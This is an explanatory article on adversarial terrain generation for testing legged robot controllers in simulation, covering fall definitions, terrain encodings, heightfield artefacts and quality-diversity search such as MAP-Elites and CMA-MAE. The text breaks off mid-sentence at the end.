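# Adversarial terrain generation for testing legged robot controllers

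## What does it mean to test a legged robot with adversarial terrain?

Adversarial terrain generation is a way of looking for weaknesses in a legged robot's controller, the program that turns sensor readings and a walking command, such as "forward at half a metre per second", into commands for the joints. Research papers also call the controller the policy. A second program, the terrain generator, shapes the ground in a physics simulation by raising steps, opening gaps, tilting slopes or lowering friction. It runs the robot over this terrain and uses the outcome to propose terrain that should be harder for the robot. The generator must be able to run the controller many times, but it doesn't need access to the controller's inner workings.

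Simulation makes this kind of testing practical because a simulated fall damages no hardware and one graphics processor can run thousands of robots at once. But most published terrain generators use the same tools to create terrain for training, and few look for faults in a finished controller. Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) built a generator that does, described in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, and call the topic underexplored. A success rate means little unless the reader knows whether the terrain was generated for training or testing.

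### How a controller learns to walk

Most of these controllers are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The network acts, a formula scores the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a network quickly by simulating 4,096 copies of ANYmal C, a four-legged robot, on a single graphics processor. Fifty times a second, the network receives the body's velocity and tilt, the position and speed of every joint, its own previous output, and 108 measurements of the height of the ground around the robot. It outputs a target position for each joint, and a conventional feedback loop converts the target into motor torque.

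The score is a sum of nine terms. The main ones reward following the commanded velocity, and others penalize high torques, jerky motion and collisions at the knees or shanks. Every 24 steps, about half a second of simulated time, the learning algorithm pools the 98,304 samples from all the robots and updates their shared network. A robot starts over when its body touches something or when 20 seconds have passed. After 1,500 updates, which took less than 20 minutes, the controller was good enough to run on the physical robot.

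A simulator never matches the world exactly, so Rudin and colleagues also varied the physics during training. They gave each robot a different friction coefficient, between 0.5 and 1.25. This coefficient is the largest ratio of sideways to perpendicular force a foot can bear before it slips. They also added noise to the measurements and pushed the robots every ten seconds. Training on terrain and physical parameters drawn at random from fixed ranges is called domain randomisation.

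The 108 height measurements make this a perceptive controller. A blind controller receives only measurements of the robot's own body, so a step has no effect on its behaviour until a foot hits it. In *Explicit Stair Geometry Conditioning for Robust Humanoid Locomotion*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds for a simulated humanoid on randomised stairs, with the same network, scoring and optimiser. The blind controller succeeded 52% of the time and the one with a height map 88%. According to *StairMaster* (2026), blind controllers can manage standard solid stairs but become unreliable on hollow ones, where a foot can go through the opening.

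Perceptive controllers can also fail when their measurements of the terrain are wrong. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fed heavily corrupted depth images to simulated quadrupeds on slopes, stairs and rough ground. On each of five terrain types, a controller that had never practised walking without the camera failed all 100 test episodes, while their own controller, which detects and ignores unreliable images, succeeded in 95 to 100. A terrain generator that changes only the shape of the ground therefore tests a perceptive robot less thoroughly than a blind one, for which it covers most causes of failure.

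### What counts as a fall

People recognise a fall when they see one, but a search over millions of simulated steps needs a rule that a computer can check. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, state theirs fully. They compare methods of choosing training terrain on five simulated quadrupeds, and a robot has fallen when either of two things happens:

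- its trunk drops below 0.6 of its standing height above the terrain directly beneath it;
- the vertical component of gravity, measured in the trunk's own frame, rises above −0.4.

The second condition is a tilt limit. The component is −1 when the robot stands level and 0 when it lies on its side, and it reaches −0.4 at a tilt of about 66 degrees. The first condition needs to measure height "above the terrain directly beneath it" rather than from a fixed zero. For a robot that stands 30 cm tall, the limit is 18 cm. If height were measured from a fixed zero, this robot would count as fallen while standing normally at the bottom of a 15 cm pit, and a generator that searches for falls would soon produce only pits.

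Other groups define a fall by contact instead of height. Rudin and colleagues count any contact of the robot's base as a crash, and Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues count a collision between the pelvis and the ground for the two-legged robot Cassie. A robot that sinks into a deep crouch without its body touching anything has fallen under the height rule but not under the contact rules, so fall rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

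A robot can fail without falling, for example by freezing at the edge of a gap, so Gilewicz and colleagues also require it to end a minimum distance from its starting point, scaled to its size. But some of their walking commands include turning, which can keep a robot from getting that far away, so some failures have nothing to do with the terrain. Even if they followed every command perfectly, Boston Dynamics' Spot would reach the required distance on only about 62% of levels and Unitree's Go1 on about 70%.

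### Hand-made, random and searched ground

Traditionally, an engineer designs the test course, such as a staircase, a ramp or a field of blocks. Rudin and colleagues tested their finished controller this way, and it succeeded nearly 100% of the time on stairs with steps up to 20 cm, which were the hardest stairs in training and close to the physical limit of the robot's legs. Results like this are easy to repeat and interpret. But they cover only the difficulties someone thought of, and in this case the test terrain was of the same types as the training terrain.

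Random sampling covers a wider range of terrain. *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* (2025) describes a simple procedure, used there for training, that picks a class of terrain *c* (waves, stepping stones, boxes), draws its parameters *θ* uniformly from fixed ranges, and computes the ground height at each point.

*c* ~ Cat(*α*),  *θ* ~ U(*θ*min, *θ*max),  *h*(*x*, *y*) = *g*(*x*, *y*; *c*, *θ*)

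Here *α* sets how often each class appears, and *g* is the code that builds the surface. A level is one such terrain, together with its parameters and random seed.

The usefulness of the test then depends on the ranges from which the terrain parameters are drawn, because a test that nearly all controllers pass, or nearly all fail, is poor at telling good controllers from bad ones. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues, who describe each terrain with 64 numbers, found that random draws tended to be too easy. Gilewicz and colleagues, who use eight parameters, had the opposite problem at full difficulty. They trained controllers with fourteen methods, and on three of the five robots the best method solved no more than 5% of those levels.

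Even with sensible ranges, random terrain can miss narrow faults. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues found a controller that veered to one side only on platforms of a specific width. As a hypothetical example, suppose a fault appears only when the width falls inside a band covering 2% of the allowed range, the height is in the top tenth of its range, and the approach angle is in one particular tenth. Then one random level in 5,000 triggers it, and a test on 1,000 random levels has about an 18% chance of including at least one. If only one does, the tester might dismiss that odd run as noise. A hand-made course with platforms of three or four round-numbered widths could easily miss the band.

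A search that reacts to the controller's behaviour has more information than random sampling, because it uses runs in which nothing went badly wrong. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method, a cost function that measures how close each run came to failure. For a walking robot, this could be the lowest height of the trunk or the largest error in heading. The generator keeps the terrain changes that bring the robot closer to failure and builds on them. If the heading error grows gradually as the platform approaches the width that causes the fault, the search can use that growth to find the width. If the fault appears abruptly, with no increase in error at nearby widths, the search loses most of its advantage over random sampling.

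Tests by Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues allow a rough comparison of all three kinds of ground. The researchers took controllers with extra training on hand-made terrain and counted the episodes in which the robot's body didn't collide with anything. They made the random terrain deliberately hard, with every bump at its full height and every hollow at its full depth.

| Test terrain | Cassie (two legs) | ANYmal (four legs) |
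|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 99.7% | 97.1% |
| Hard random | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| Searched | 74.3% | 59.8% |

Judged only on the hand-made course, the Cassie controller looks almost finished. The result in the bottom row needs careful interpretation, because the search generated that terrain against an earlier version of the same controller and did not check whether any controller could cross it.

### The difficulty ladder

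One widely used scheme reacts to the robot without running a search. Rudin and colleagues introduced it as a curriculum, a rule that decides which terrain a controller trains on next, and Gilewicz and colleagues call it the de facto standard in legged-robot training.

The simulator lays out 8-by-8-metre tiles in a large grid. Each column holds one type of terrain (slopes, rough ground, scattered obstacles or stairs), and each row is a little harder than the one before. Stairs and obstacles grow from 5 to 20 cm, and slopes steepen from 0 to 25 degrees. A robot starts at the centre of a tile with a random heading and speed command. If it walks off the tile, it starts its next episode one row harder. If it covers less than half the distance it would travel at its commanded speed, it drops back a row. Otherwise, it stays in the same row. At 0.3 m/s, for example, a robot would travel 6 metres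 in a 20-second episode, so it moves up if it gets past the edge, at least 4 metres away, and moves down if it covers less than 3 metres. Robots that clear the hardest row go to a random one, so that the network stays able to handle easier ground.

The scheme takes almost no computation to run, because the whole landscape is built at the start and the program only has to move robots around on it. The robots' positions also show how training is progressing. After 500 updates the robots could cross slopes and descend stairs but were still learning to climb stairs and cross obstacles, and after 1,000 they had reached the top row of every terrain type. Wang and colleagues still train this way, with ten rows per terrain type and gaps of up to 80 cm.

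The ladder is a weak way to find faults because it can move a robot only along rows of terrain that somebody laid out in advance, each ordered by a single measure of difficulty. Li, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this ordering often does not exist, because nobody can say whether walking slowly on stairs is harder than running on gravel. A platform that causes trouble only at one intermediate width also has no natural place on a ladder.

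### Faults, fall rates and training ground

A terrain generator can find faults in a frozen controller (one that no longer learns), estimate how often that controller falls, or supply ground for training. Corso and colleagues give exact definitions of the first two for automated systems in general, and these carry over to terrain easily. Write *x* for a level and *f*(*x*) for the robot's motion on it. Finding a fault, which they call falsification, means finding any *x* for which *f*(*x*) includes a fall. Estimating the fall rate means computing

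*P*fail = E[ **1**{*f*(*x*) includes a fall} ],

where the bracket is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, and the average runs over levels drawn from a distribution *p*(*x*). That distribution has to state how likely each terrain is in the place where the robot will work. Corso and colleagues also define a task in between, finding the most probable level that causes a fall, and it needs *p*(*x*) too.

Falsification reveals almost nothing about how often a robot will fall in normal use. A search might find a thousand terrains that make the robot fall, even if it would fall only once a year in an ordinary building. Those terrains also may not represent the range of faults in the controller. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most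 severe one.

Plain sampling from *p*(*x*), by contrast, uses nearly all of its computing time on uneventful walks if only one level in 10,000 causes a fall. The standard remedy is importance sampling, which draws levels from another distribution *q*(*x*) that favours difficult ground, then weights each fall by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) to undo the bias. Somebody must still write down *p*(*x*), and uniform draws from convenient ranges are no substitute. Gilewicz and colleagues trained controllers for W01-TEK, a quadruped from Wrocław, with a version of the ladder, then tested them on random levels. The same controllers succeeded on 87.7% of levels at a quarter of full difficulty and 43.5% at full difficulty, and neither figure is the success rate for any real place.

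The robot must also sometimes do well on the terrain used for training. If every attempt ends in the same early fall with the same low score, the learning algorithm cannot distinguish better actions from worse ones. In an experiment by Li and colleagues with a simulated ANYmal D, two sampling rules kept choosing tasks at which the robot always failed, and performance on those tasks did not improve. Those tasks were bands of walking speed on flat ground, but Gilewicz and colleagues report something similar for terrain. Go1 controllers trained on random levels across the full range later solved 34.9% of moderate levels, while controllers trained only on easy levels solved 61.6%.

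The terrain found by a fault search can also be useful for training. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues continued training their Cassie controller on an even mix of hand-made and searched terrain. Its success rate on searched levels it had not trained on was 95.7%, compared with 74.3% after the same amount of extra training on hand-made terrain alone, and its performance on the hand-made course did not drop. This may have worked because the searched terrain was hard, but the controller could usually cross it even without training on such terrain. *FCTS* (2026) links fault search and training more closely by building each new training level from the record of an observed failure, including where it happened and what state the robot was in.

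Testing a controller on the terrain it was trained on works less well. By the end of training, the controller has usually mastered all of that terrain's difficulty levels, so a good score mostly confirms that the training worked.

A useful test needs passable terrain, meaning terrain that some controller could cross with the same robot. The easiest way to make a robot fail is to build something impassable, such as a wall higher than its legs can reach, but that failure reveals a limit of the robot's body, not a fault in its controller. This problem shapes much of the research on generators. Some generators therefore maximise regret instead of counting falls. Regret is the gap between the best achievable result on a terrain and the result of the controller under test.

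## How is ground described so that a search can change it?

A terrain generator changes a list of numbers, and a fixed formula, called the terrain's encoding, turns the list into ground. A search can find a fault only if some setting of the numbers produces terrain that triggers it.

Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues found that one controller veers to one side on platforms of a specific width. They found this fault because their formula can build a long, straight platform and change its width a little at a time. Gilewicz and colleagues use a formula that arranges slopes, stairs and gaps in rings around the robot's starting point. Its random pattern could produce such a platform only by chance, so a search using this formula would almost certainly miss the fault.

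### Eight named features

Gilewicz and colleagues use the same encoding to train controllers and then to test them. It consists of eight numbers, each with a plain physical meaning. The lengths below are for a reference robot, and the benchmark multiplies them by each robot's size.

| Parameter | Range | Flat value |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | −20° to +18° | 0° |
| Step height | −8 to +5 cm | 0 cm |
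| Step width | 15 to 60 cm | 37.5 cm |
| Noise height | 0 to 10 cm | 0 cm |
| Noise wavelength | 20 to 100 cm | 60 cm |
| Gap width | 0 to 6 cm | 0 cm |
| Block height | 0 to 6 cm | 0 cm |
| Block size | 15 to 60 cm | 37.5 cm |

The flat value is the setting at which a feature disappears. Widths and wavelengths have no such setting, so their flat value is the middle of the range.

The robot starts at the centre of a 6-by-6-metre square, on a flat disc with a radius of 55 cm. Over the next 20 cm a factor *τ* rises from 0 to 1 and fades the terrain in. With *δ* for the distance past the end of this strip, the height of the ground is

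*h*(*x*, *y*) = *τ* · [ tan(*φ*) · *δ* + *S* · ⌊*δ* / *W*⌋ + *A* · *n*(*x*, *y*) + *B* · *b*(*x*, *y*) − *D* · *g*(*δ*) ]

The first term is a slope with angle *φ*. The second is a staircase with step height *S* and step width *W*, and its brackets round down, so the ground stays level along each step and then jumps. The third is smooth noise, *n*, and the fourth is a patchwork of level blocks, *b*. Both vary between −1 and 1, and *A* and *B* set their size in centimetres. In the last term, *g* is 1 inside a gap and 0 elsewhere. The gaps are ring-shaped trenches, *D* = 15 cm deep, that repeat every 60 cm.

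Suppose a level has steps 5 cm high and 30 cm wide and is otherwise flat. At *δ* = 95 cm, 95/30 is 3.17, which rounds down to 3 steps, so the ground there is 15 cm high.

To make a level easier, the benchmark moves all eight numbers towards their flat values by the same fraction:

*θ*d = *θ*flat + *d* · (*θ* − *θ*flat)

At difficulty *d* = 0.25, the step height in the example falls from 5 cm to 1.25 cm, and the step width grows from 30 cm to 37.5 + 0.25 × (30 − 37.5) = 35.6 cm. Since 95/35.6 is 2.67, which rounds down to 2 steps, the ground at this spot is 2.5 cm high, a sixth of its height at full difficulty.

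The number *d* limits how far a level can get from flat, but it doesn't measure how hard the level is. A level whose eight numbers all lie near their flat values is easy even at *d* = 1. Extreme settings can also produce milder terrain than expected, because the benchmark cuts off all heights beyond 30 cm. Without this limit, adding an 18-degree slope to the 5 cm staircase would raise the ground to 46 cm over a distance of 95 cm. Instead, the ground reaches 30 cm after about 62 cm and stays flat from there.

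The success rate also combines runs over very different amounts of terrain, because faster commands take the robot much further. To succeed, the robot must end at least 1 m from its starting point (again in reference lengths), and the terrain reaches full strength only after 75 cm. A robot that perfectly follows the slowest test command covers 1.2 m, which takes it up a single 30 cm step.

### Eight overlapping bumps

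Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues, whose generator tests a finished controller, start from smooth bumps instead of named obstacles. Their terrain is a strip 16 m long and 8 m wide, and its height is the sum of eight Super-Gaussians, which are bell curves with an adjustable exponent:

*h*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *w* · exp[ −(|*x*′| / *a*)^(2*p*) − (|*y*′| / *b*)^(2*q*) ]

Here *x*′ and *y*′ are distances from the bump's centre, measured along the bump's axes. Each bump is defined by eight numbers: two for its centre, one for its rotation, one for its height *w*, two half-widths *a* and *b*, and two exponents *p* and *q*. The centre can lie anywhere in a 4-by-4-metre square in the middle of the strip. The half-widths range from 0.5 to 3 m, the exponents from 1 to 4, and the height from −25 to +25 cm, where a negative height makes a hollow. There are eight bumps, which gives the 64 parameters.

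The exponent controls how abruptly the bump ends. An exponent of 1 gives an ordinary bell curve, and an exponent of 4 gives something close to a flat-topped platform. Halfway from the centre to the half-width, a 25 cm bump is 19.5 cm high with exponent 1 and 24.9 cm high with exponent 4. At the half-width, both are 9.2 cm high. At one and a half times the half-width, the bell curve is still 2.6 cm high, while the platform's height is practically zero.

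Even so, the sides of a platform are never vertical. Along one axis, with *u* = *x*′/*a*, the slope of the side is

(*w* / *a*) · 2*p* · *u*^(2*p* − 1) · exp(−*u*^(2*p*))

and it is steepest where *u*^(2*p*) = (2*p* − 1)/(2*p*). For *p* = 4 this is 98% of the way to the half-width, and the slope there is 2.97 · *w*/*a*. The tallest, narrowest bump has *w* = 0.25 m and *a* = 0.5 m, which gives a slope of 1.48, or about 56 degrees. With exponent 1 the same bump would reach only 23 degrees. A vertical stair riser is therefore out of reach for a single bump.

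Overlapping bumps can make steeper slopes. If the edge of a 25 cm platform meets the edge of a 25 cm hollow at the steepest point of both, the gradient doubles and the angle reaches 71 degrees. Eight identical bumps in the same place would reach 85 degrees, but would form a hill 2 m high that no robot of this size could climb. The search can therefore get close to a vertical edge only with large height differences, so it can't build the low, sharp kerb that people trip over.

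Single bumps are also never much less than a metre across, so a trench made from one is wide enough for a robot to walk down into and back out of, whereas the 6 cm trenches of Gilewicz and colleagues can catch a foot. When a program draws the 64 numbers at random, the average half-width is 1.75 m in an area 4 m across, so most bumps merge into broad mounds. This may be why Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues found that randomly drawn terrain tended to be too easy.

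### One bump in front of the robot

Both encodings fix the terrain before the robot starts walking. Whether a robot trips over a small obstacle often depends on where the obstacle is when a foot comes down, which depends on every earlier step. The first encoding lets a search make all the blocks taller, but it has no parameter for moving one block under the robot's left front foot.

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, describe the ground relative to the robot instead. They simulate Go2, a four-legged robot made by Unitree, and use the terrain both to collect training data and to estimate how often the controller fails. At each time step, their program chooses one bump or hollow with four numbers:

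- distance ahead of the robot, 10 to 80 cm;
- offset to the side, up to 30 cm left or right;
- radius, 10 to 50 cm;
- height, −10 to +10 cm.

The range of each of the four numbers is divided into ten bins, which gives 10,000 candidates, few enough to consider all of them every time. A small neural network takes the robot's state, 16 measurements of the ground and a candidate's four numbers, and estimates how likely that candidate is to lead to a failure. It scores all 10,000 in about 0.18 milliseconds on one graphics card.

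The ten bins are coarse. Neighbouring heights differ by about 2 cm and neighbouring distances by 7 or 8 cm, so a fault that appears only in a narrower band can fall between two bins. Each choice sets four numbers, which gives 10,000 options per step. An evaluation run lasts up to 30 steps, which allows 10,000 to the power of 30 sequences of bumps. The network avoids searching all of these by evaluating one step at a time, but it can miss a trap that needs two badly placed bumps in a row, unless the first one already looks risky.

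When terrain depends on the robot's movements, its parameters don't describe a fixed piece of ground, so a controller that walks differently will meet bumps in different places. Such terrain is also a problem for perceptive controllers, because a bump could appear 10 cm ahead on ground they have already measured as flat.

### What the grid does to edges

A program evaluates the formula at regularly spaced points and stores the results in a heightfield, a grid with one height for each horizontal position. The simulator uses this grid instead of the formula, so the terrain is quick to replace, which a search has to do thousands of times. Gilewicz and colleagues put 256 levels side by side in one large heightfield and can overwrite all of them without rebuilding the simulation.

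Physics engines fill in the surface between the grid points with flat triangles. The Newton engine can split each grid cell into two triangles, and MotrixSim's *Height Fields (HField)* describes a simulator that treats the ground as a set of triangular prisms. Either way, a sudden step between neighbouring points becomes a ramp one cell long, so its steepness depends on the grid spacing.

| Grid spacing | 5 cm step | 20 cm step |
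|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 45° | 76° |
| 10 cm | 27° | 63° |
| 25 cm | 11° | 39° |

Gilewicz and colleagues use a grid with points 5 cm apart. The simulator Genesis World defaults to 25 cm, which turns even a tall stair into a moderately steep slope. Some toolkits, such as UniLabSim's *Procedural Terrain*, use one spacing for every terrain type. *Procedural Terrain* stores them all, including stairs, as heightfields.

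With 5 cm spacing, the tallest upward step in the first encoding is a 45-degree ramp. At difficulty 0.25, which Gilewicz and colleagues use for their main results, the same step is only 1.25 cm high and forms a 14-degree ramp, which a foot can hardly catch on. Success on these levels is therefore evidence that a controller can walk on uneven ground, but weak evidence that it can handle stairs.

The grid distorts narrow gaps more. A trench 3 cm wide passes between the grid points along much of its length, so the robot meets a ring of separate pits instead of a continuous trench. Where the trench includes a point, the triangles around it widen the hole to about 10 cm at the top. Gilewicz and colleagues report that their Go1 controllers could pass gaps of at most 2.7 cm, but that is the gap width in the encoding, and the holes the robots stepped into had a different shape.

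Some simulators correct for this by turning steep ramps into vertical walls. The terrain generator in Isaac Lab, a toolkit for training robots in simulation, does this by default wherever the slope exceeds 0.75, or about 37 degrees, according to its manual, *omni.isaac.lab.terrains*. Its grid points are 10 cm apart by default, so the rule applies when two neighbouring points differ in height by more than 7.5 cm. A 20 cm stair therefore gets a vertical riser, while a 5 cm step remains a ramp.

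This correction can change what terrain an encoding can produce. The steepest single bump has a 56-degree side, well above the threshold, so with these defaults the correction would turn most of that side into a wall, and the encoding could produce vertical edges after all. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues don't state their grid spacing or whether they used a threshold, so their formula alone isn't enough to tell which edges their robots met.

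The correction also makes the terrain change abruptly. On a 10 cm grid, a 7 cm step is a 35-degree ramp and an 8 cm step is a wall. If a search raises the step one centimetre at a time, the robot will cope and then suddenly fail, even if nothing about the controller changes abruptly between the two heights. By contrast, Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.terrains.height_field.hf_terrains* rounds heights to the nearest vertical unit, 5 mm by default, so an adjustment of 1 or 2 mm often leaves the ground unchanged and the extra run provides no information.

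A finer grid reduces these errors, but halving the spacing quadruples the number of cells.

### What a heightfield leaves out

A heightfield stores one height per position, so it can't represent anything with space underneath, such as a table, a low pipe or the projecting lip of a stair. It can't represent hollow stairs either, because it fills the opening below each step with solid ground. Blind controllers tend to become unreliable on hollow stairs, and a search over heightfields can't find this failure.

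The ground also can't move. Heightfields in Newton are always static, and terrain in Genesis World is a static rigid object. This rules out gravel that rolls underfoot, planks that tip and mud that gives way, all of which can make a robot fall even when the shape of the ground is harmless. A heightfield also doesn't store friction, so a search for slippery patches needs a second map. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues leave varying friction and stiffness to future work.

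Isaac Lab can also build terrain directly from triangles, and a triangle mesh can include overhangs. It may also need fewer triangles than a heightfield. An 8-by-8-metre heightfield with 10 cm spacing has 6,400 cells, which become 12,800 triangles when it is converted to a mesh, while ten stairs made of simple boxes need 120. For this reason, Isaac Lab describes meshes as more efficient. Newton, however, describes heightfields as using less memory than a mesh of the same detailed surface.

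Heightfields suit a search because any list of heights gives a continuous surface that a robot can stand on. If a program moves the corners of a mesh at random, triangles can pass through each other or leave holes, and the robot may fall because of these defects rather than because of how it walks.

### Few numbers or many

Describing the ground with more numbers allows more shapes, but the space to search grows very quickly. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs in about 30 seconds on two graphics cards. At that rate, one run on each of He and colleagues' 10,000 bumps would take a little over a minute. If each of the eight numbers in the first encoding could take ten values, there would be 100 million levels, and running each once would take almost nine days. With 64 numbers, there would be 10^64 levels, far too many to simulate.

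A search doesn't try every combination, so 64 numbers can still be manageable. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues write that the search space has to stay fairly small, and that in their experience 64 numbers were few enough to search efficiently but enough to describe a large variety of terrain. They give no results for four or sixteen bumps, so it's hard to tell how much this choice matters. Part of their space is also redundant, because the order of the bumps doesn't affect the ground. A terrain with eight different bumps has at least 40,320 descriptions, one for each order.

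Describing the ground with few numbers also makes failures easier to explain. Gilewicz and colleagues can increase one feature in six steps, keep the others flat, and report the largest value at which the robot still succeeds half the time. For upward stairs, the best result on Go1 was 4.1 cm. An engineer can act on a number like that. A failure on eight overlapping bumps is harder to interpret, and somebody usually has to watch the robot to see what went wrong.

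At the other extreme, a generator could treat every grid point as a separate number. For the 16-by-8-metre strip at 10 cm spacing, that means about 13,000 numbers. They could describe any surface the grid can represent, but nearly all random settings would produce fields of spikes, and a small change to one point would rarely affect the robot. Some generators avoid this by using a neural network trained to turn a short list of numbers into plausible ground. Others write the terrain as program code, which can add a new kind of obstacle without a new parameter for every point.

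## How does a search find terrain that makes one controller fail?

Because a search has 64 numbers to set, it has to use the result of each run to choose the next terrain. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues built a search that treats the frozen controller as a black box and returns a collection of terrains that trouble the robot in different ways.

The main controller tested was a perceptive one for the two-legged robot Cassie, trained on stairs, sloped pyramids, random noise and scattered obstacles using code published by Rudin and colleagues. In each test run, the robot has 20 seconds to cross the terrain at 0.75 m/s while facing a goal on the far side. The simulation recalculates the walking commands at every time step to steer the robot back if it drifts off course. This search changes only the ground, whereas Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked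 quadruped controllers with learned pushes and altered walking commands.

### An archive with one terrain per kind of failure

To avoid converging on a single failure, the researchers use quality-diversity search, which returns an archive of good solutions that differ in chosen ways. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a simple version called MAP-Elites. One of its examples is a search for the fastest robot of every height and weight. In a fault search, the hardest terrain for the controller replaces the fastest robot, and measures of how the robot fails replace height and weight.

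The archive is a grid of cells, each of which holds at most one terrain. The search fills it as follows:

1. Generate some terrains at random, simulate the robot on each one, and file them in the grid.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a slightly altered copy of its terrain.
3. Simulate the robot on the copy. Compute a score for how hard the terrain is, and a set of descriptors that determine which cell it belongs to.
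4. If that cell is empty, keep the copy. If it is occupied, keep whichever terrain has the higher score.
5. Return to step 2 until the computing budget runs out.

A new terrain competes only with the terrain already in its cell. Terrain that makes the robot veer slightly can therefore stay in the archive even if the search has also found a ledge that makes the robot fall every time. The search can also fill one cell by changing terrain from another. A small change to terrain that causes stumbling may produce terrain that causes veering, which belongs in a different cell. Mouret and Clune cite evidence that MAP-Elites finds better solutions for each cell than a separate search for that cell does.

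### Six descriptors

For Cassie, Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues record five penalties and add each one up over the whole run:

- error in turning speed;
- error in forward speed;
- error in sideways speed;
- high contact forces with the ground;
- stumbles, which occur when a foot hits a vertical surface.

They then divide each penalty by the sum of all five. If a robot collects 4 units of turning error and 1 unit of each of the other four penalties, turning error has a share of 0.5 and the others have 0.125 each. These shares are the first five descriptors, and each has ten bins 0.1 wide. The sixth descriptor records whether the robot's pelvis hit the ground, which also ends the run.

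This gives 200,000 cells, but a terrain could reach only 3,500 of them. The shares have to add up to 1, which only 1,750 combinations of the five bins can do, and the yes-or-no descriptor doubles that number.

The penalty shares describe the kind of trouble the robot had but not how severe it was, so a robot that crosses with tiny errors can land in the same cell as one that barely stays upright. The search uses the score to choose which terrain to keep in each cell, but if it never finds hard terrain for a cell, a mild one remains there. The shares also depend on how the researchers scaled the five penalties to make them similar in size, and the researchers don't list the scaling factors. A failure that has no descriptor, such as an overheating motor, gets no cells of its own.

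### Proposals that adapt

MAP-Elites changes terrain at random, and when the terrain is described by 64 numbers, most random changes are useless. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues therefore use CMA-MAE, which combines the MAP-Elites archive with an optimiser called CMA-ES. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2022) introduced this algorithm.

CMA-ES draws a batch of candidates from a normal distribution centred on its current position in the search space. It ranks them, moves the centre towards the best ones, and stretches the distribution in the directions that led to better results. If the robot does worse whenever one bump gets taller and another gets narrower, later candidates will tend to combine both changes.

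The cloud moves according to how the algorithm ranks the candidates. CMA-ME, the predecessor of CMA-MAE, ranks them by how much they improve the archive. In an example from Fontaine and Nikolaidis, a cell's occupant scores 0.3 and the search finds a candidate for that cell that scores 99. The cloud moves towards the new candidate because it is an improvement of 98.7. The next candidate for the same cell scores 100, an improvement of only 1, so the cloud moves away from the best region it has found.

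CMA-MAE avoids this by giving each cell a threshold *t* that rises gradually. The algorithm ranks a candidate by its score *f* minus the threshold. If the difference is positive, the candidate takes over the cell, and the threshold becomes

*t* ← (1 − *r*) · *t* + *r* · *f*

where *r* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose five candidates in a row land in the same cell with a score of 100, and the threshold starts at 0. The algorithm then credits them with these improvements:

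| Learning rate | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 96 |

With a rate of 1, the algorithm behaves like CMA-ME and leaves immediately. With a rate of 0, the threshold never moves, so the algorithm behaves like CMA-ES, which searches for high scores without regard to diversity. Fontaine and Nikolaidis used 0.01 in their main experiments, and Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues don't report their rate.

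The threshold also helps when many terrains have the same score. Every visit to a cell raises its threshold, so the cloud drifts towards cells it has visited less often. But a candidate only has to beat the threshold, so it can replace a harder terrain. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore also kept the best solution for each cell when they compared algorithms.

Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues run ten of these clouds, called emitters, side by side. In each iteration, every emitter proposes 20 terrains, and the simulator runs the robot 20 times on each one, for a total of 4,000 runs. The full search of 1,000 iterations tested 200,000 terrains in about 8 hours on two consumer graphics cards. Its 4 million runs lasted up to 20 seconds each, adding up to as much as two and a half years of simulated walking.

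### Failures that don't repeat

Each terrain needs 20 runs because tiny details can change the outcome. If the robot starts in a slightly different posture, its first foot lands in a slightly different place, which changes the steps that follow. After a few metres of rough ground, one run may end in a fall and another in a normal walk.

A search that runs the robot only once on each terrain can't distinguish terrain that reliably makes it fall from terrain where it fell by chance. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, explain that MAP-Elites keeps the best results it sees, so its archive fills with lucky results. Suppose a search tries 10,000 terrains, and on each one the robot falls on average once in 20 runs. With one run per terrain, the search would record about 500 falls, and a tester who reran one of those terrains would usually see the robot walk across it.

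Unstable terrain can also make the archive look more diverse than it is. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* that a solution with variable outcomes can end up in several cells. The archive may then contain many versions of a few unstable terrains.

Averaging over 20 runs reduces both problems but makes the search take 20 times as much computation. Flageat and Cully describe a scheme that takes less, running each new candidate once and rerunning the whole archive once per iteration. For 200 new candidates and an archive of about 900 terrains, that would be about 1,100 runs per iteration instead of 4,000.

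The collision descriptor remains unreliable even with 20 runs, because a single collision sets it to yes. If the robot falls on a terrain 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance of at least one fall in 20 runs. Two batches of 20 runs would give different descriptor values almost half the time.

*FCTS*, which generates terrain for training, handles variable outcomes by running the controller 512 times on a fixed set of terrains and finding the distance at which the robot most often stops. This identifies a typical failure to train against but, by design, ignores rarer ones.

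### What the search maximises

Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues also use the repeated runs to compute the score of a terrain:

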